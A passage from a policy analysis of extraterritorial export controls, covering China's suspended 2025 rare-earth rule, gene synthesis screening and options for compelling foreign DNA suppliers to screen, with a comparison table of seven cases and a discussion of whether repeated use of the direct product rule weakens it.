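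The threshold was 0.1% of the product's value, compared with 25% under the ordinary American de minimis rule. If a listed $60 million scanner contained $60,000 of Chinese rare earths, Beijing would claim authority over where ASML sold it. The American rule would apply only if the scanner contained $15 million of controlled American parts. The ministry also claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese technology for refining rare earths or making magnets, which is in effect a direct product rule. It would normally refuse licences for foreign militaries and would decide case by case on uses connected with chips at 14 nm and below.

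Under the two countries' rules, ASML might have needed China's permission to sell a scanner to Intel and US permission to sell one to SMIC.

China suspended the October measures in November 2025, before the 0.1% threshold took effect, as part of the truce in which Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to lapse, the ministry extended it to 10 January 2027 without giving other details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* that the two governments formalised the extension of their wider truce ahead of an expected meeting between Trump and Xi. Global Rift points out that an older rule, in force since April 2025, still requires exporters in China to get a licence for each shipment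 of seven other rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium used in high-performance magnets.

The extraterritorial part of China's rules never took effect, so nobody can say whether foreign companies would have obeyed it. Beijing would have struggled to trace small amounts of metal through foreign supply chains. But it could have refused the next shipment of magnets to any company it suspected, just as Washington could withhold light sources from ASML.

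The April controls show how strong that threat is. China's exports of rare earth magnets fell by about 74% in May 2025 from a year earlier, and some carmakers abroad had to stop production. That summer Washington lifted new restrictions on chip design software as part of a deal to restore supplies. China got this concession with ordinary controls on its own exports, so the extraterritorial claim may have mattered less than China's monopoly.

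Any state with a near-monopoly on an input that others need can therefore use the method. Beijing copied the American design closely, including a rule for companies at least 50% owned by listed ones. American officials who defend jurisdiction over a Dutch scanner because of one chip inside it will find it hard to explain why a few magnets in the same machine should not give Beijing the same claim.

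### Gene synthesis: who makes DNA to order

Gene synthesis companies make DNA from a digital sequence that a customer sends them. Most orders serve ordinary medicine and research, but the same service could help someone build a dangerous virus. Screening means checking both the sequence and the customer before shipping. Governments want every supplier to refuse a very small number of orders. This differs from the aim of tool controls, because governments don't want to stop the DNA trade or cut off a country.

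About 200 companies make gene-length DNA, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a policy guide from the Institute for Progress. China has 33% of them, the United States 25% and the EU 11%. Up to five times as many manufacturers make short strands of DNA, which laboratories can join into longer ones.

A broader count by IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, includes resellers and makers of benchtop machines that print DNA in a laboratory. It finds more than 700 companies in 81 countries, according to a copy of its page on Longterm Wiki. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of the companies have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without saying so. Some companies that do screen do it badly. In one test the paper describes, 36 of 38 companies shipped hazardous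 material to a fictitious organisation that had no laboratory.

Rules on nucleic acid synthesis screening differ by country. Britain has voluntary guidance. The EU is considering a law with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, and expects to adopt it in 2027. According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), China and India have no national policy, though large Chinese firms such as BGI and Tsingke belong to an industry group whose members agree to screen.

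On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy takes full effect in October 2027 and that violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy does not cover privately funded buyers.

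### Could Washington compel foreign DNA makers to screen?

No government or legislator appears to have proposed a direct product rule for synthetic DNA. The closest proposal is in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*, which urges Congress to put foreign companies that do not screen on the Entity List. It says this would stop Americans from dealing with them, but the Entity List restricts what people may send to a listed company and does not by itself forbid buying from it. The rest of this analysis is therefore inference from the other cases.

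Washington could probably write such a rule legally, because machines that make DNA contain chips, and Commerce has already presumed that chips are made with American equipment. Making companies obey it would be much harder. Phosphoramidites, the chemical building blocks of DNA, are the most obvious input to withhold. Thermo Fisher makes them in Milwaukee, but MarketPublishers' *Global Phosphoramidites for Oligonucleotide Synthesis Market Research Report 2025* lists 12 other producers, including Hongene Biotech and Wuhu Huaren in China, TCI in Japan and Bioneer in South Korea. A Chinese DNA company that could no longer buy from Thermo Fisher could buy from a Chinese supplier instead.

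Foreign companies do depend on the United States for one thing, screening services, because nearly all the firms that sell them are American. But withholding those services would make no sense, because it would reduce screening worldwide.

Shipments are hard to detect too, since DNA travels by post in small tubes. Border checks also can't reveal that a supplier refuses to screen its orders, so an inspector would have to place test orders to find out.

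The number of suppliers is less of an obstacle to screening than the formula above suggests. IFP argues that one company that does not screen need not defeat the screening done by the rest, as long as criminals cannot tell which company it is. It compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Theft fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars had LoJack, because thieves did not know which ones had it. This reasoning does not apply to chipmaking tools, because SMIC risks nothing by asking ten suppliers for an etcher, whereas a would-be terrorist who orders from a company that screens may go to prison.

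But the same reasoning counts heavily against a blacklist. If Commerce published the names of companies that do not screen, criminals would know which ones to buy from. Using the Entity List would also be confusing, because it already includes several BGI companies for reasons unrelated to screening.

In IFP's model, screening achieves little until 50–60% of providers do it well, and IFP's target is 80%. Only 36% of the companies making gene-length DNA are American or European, and 67% are outside China. Reaching that target therefore requires some Chinese companies to take part, and the US has no leverage over China here comparable to its leverage over the Netherlands.

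American demand for synthetic DNA gives Washington a better tool. American customers buy 30–40% of the world's supply, and Mehta and Hopkins think a screening requirement for access to the American market could cover about half of all orders. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* takes this approach, covering companies that sell synthetic DNA to people in the United States. IFP describes a German supplier that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. The German government did not have to act, and nobody threatened the company.

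Such a rule is also easier to defend legally than the direct product rule, since a country may decide what its own residents buy. Its weakness is that a foreign company could screen only its American orders. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University made a related complaint about the November policy, which applies only inside the United States. NTI wants Congress to cover sales to both American and foreign customers. If that meant a Chinese company had to screen all its orders to keep its American business, the rule would be extraterritorial of a kind, enforced by the loss of customers instead of inputs.

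### The cases side by side

The second-to-last column concerns the target's own production, except for gene synthesis, where the aim is to stop an individual or a small group from buying.

| Case | Few suppliers | Hard-to-replace input | Visible shipments | Dependent supplier governments | Buyer cannot soon make it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | Yes, mainly one | Yes, light sources and parts | Yes when new; less so for used machines and parts | Partly | Yes, for some years | Newer models blocked; older ones and servicing still available |
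| Huawei's processors (2020) | Yes, mainly TSMC | Yes, American chipmaking tools | Poor when a front company orders | Yes | Only partly; SMIC made 7 nm chips by 2023 | Severe loss, then recovery and a large breach |
| Goods for Russia (2022) | No | Varies by product | No | Partners yes; China no | Mostly yes | Partners aligned; goods leaked at higher prices |
| High-bandwidth memory (2024) | Yes, three | Yes, American chipmaking tools | Moderate | Yes | Uncertain; Chinese firms are trying | Suppliers appear to comply; China stockpiled first |
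| AI chips (from 2022) | Yes | Yes, American designs and tools | Poor after the first sale | Taiwan yes; many buyers' governments no | Only partly | Shortage in China, with smuggling; worldwide rule withdrawn |
| China's rare-earth rule (2025) | Many makers of finished goods | Yes, Chinese rare earths | Poor at a 0.1% threshold | Varies | Varies by product | Suspended before the threshold took effect |
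| Gene synthesis (no such rule) | No, about 200 to over 700 | No | Poor | Mixed; China no | Usually yes, though benchtop machines are spreading | Market access looks more promising |

Suppliers complied most readily where they were few and needed American equipment, as with Huawei and high-bandwidth memory. Whether the goods then stayed away from the target depended more on how visible they were. Seven cases are far too few for a statistical test, and Washington chose its targets partly because it expected to succeed. But the pattern makes sense, because pressure acts on suppliers and most of the leaks happened after the goods had left the supplier.

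### Whether repeated use wears the method out

Teter warns that each expansion of the direct product rule invites retaliation, makes foreign companies warier of American technology, and damages US credibility. The versions tied to the Entity List now cover more than 150 organisations affiliated with Huawei and nearly 100 that Commerce links to China's AI industry. She argues that the narrow rule in force from 1959 to 2019 preserved American influence better.

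The evidence for retaliation is good, because Beijing's October 2025 rule closely followed the American model and came soon after the Affiliates Rule. Chinese companies have clearly become warier too. Allied toolmakers show less sign of this, and none has announced a design-out.

Using a threat can also make it more credible. After TSMC dropped Huawei and Seagate paid a heavy fine for not doing so, other companies had good reason to believe that Commerce would enforce its rules. Withdrawing rules has the opposite effect. Between May and November 2025 Washington abandoned the AI Diffusion rule and, as part of bargains with China, lifted its restrictions on chip design software and suspended the Affiliates Rule. A company or government facing a new rule might reasonably wait a few months to see whether the rule survives.

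Allied governments protested little in 2020–2022 and a great deal in 2026. They may have lost patience with repeated demands, but the MATCH Act would also harm them much more than the earlier rules did, and the two explanations can't be distinguished by timing alone. South Korea's response to the next demand on its memory makers would be a useful test, since it has already accepted several American rules and, unlike the Dutch, has never had an exemption for its chips.
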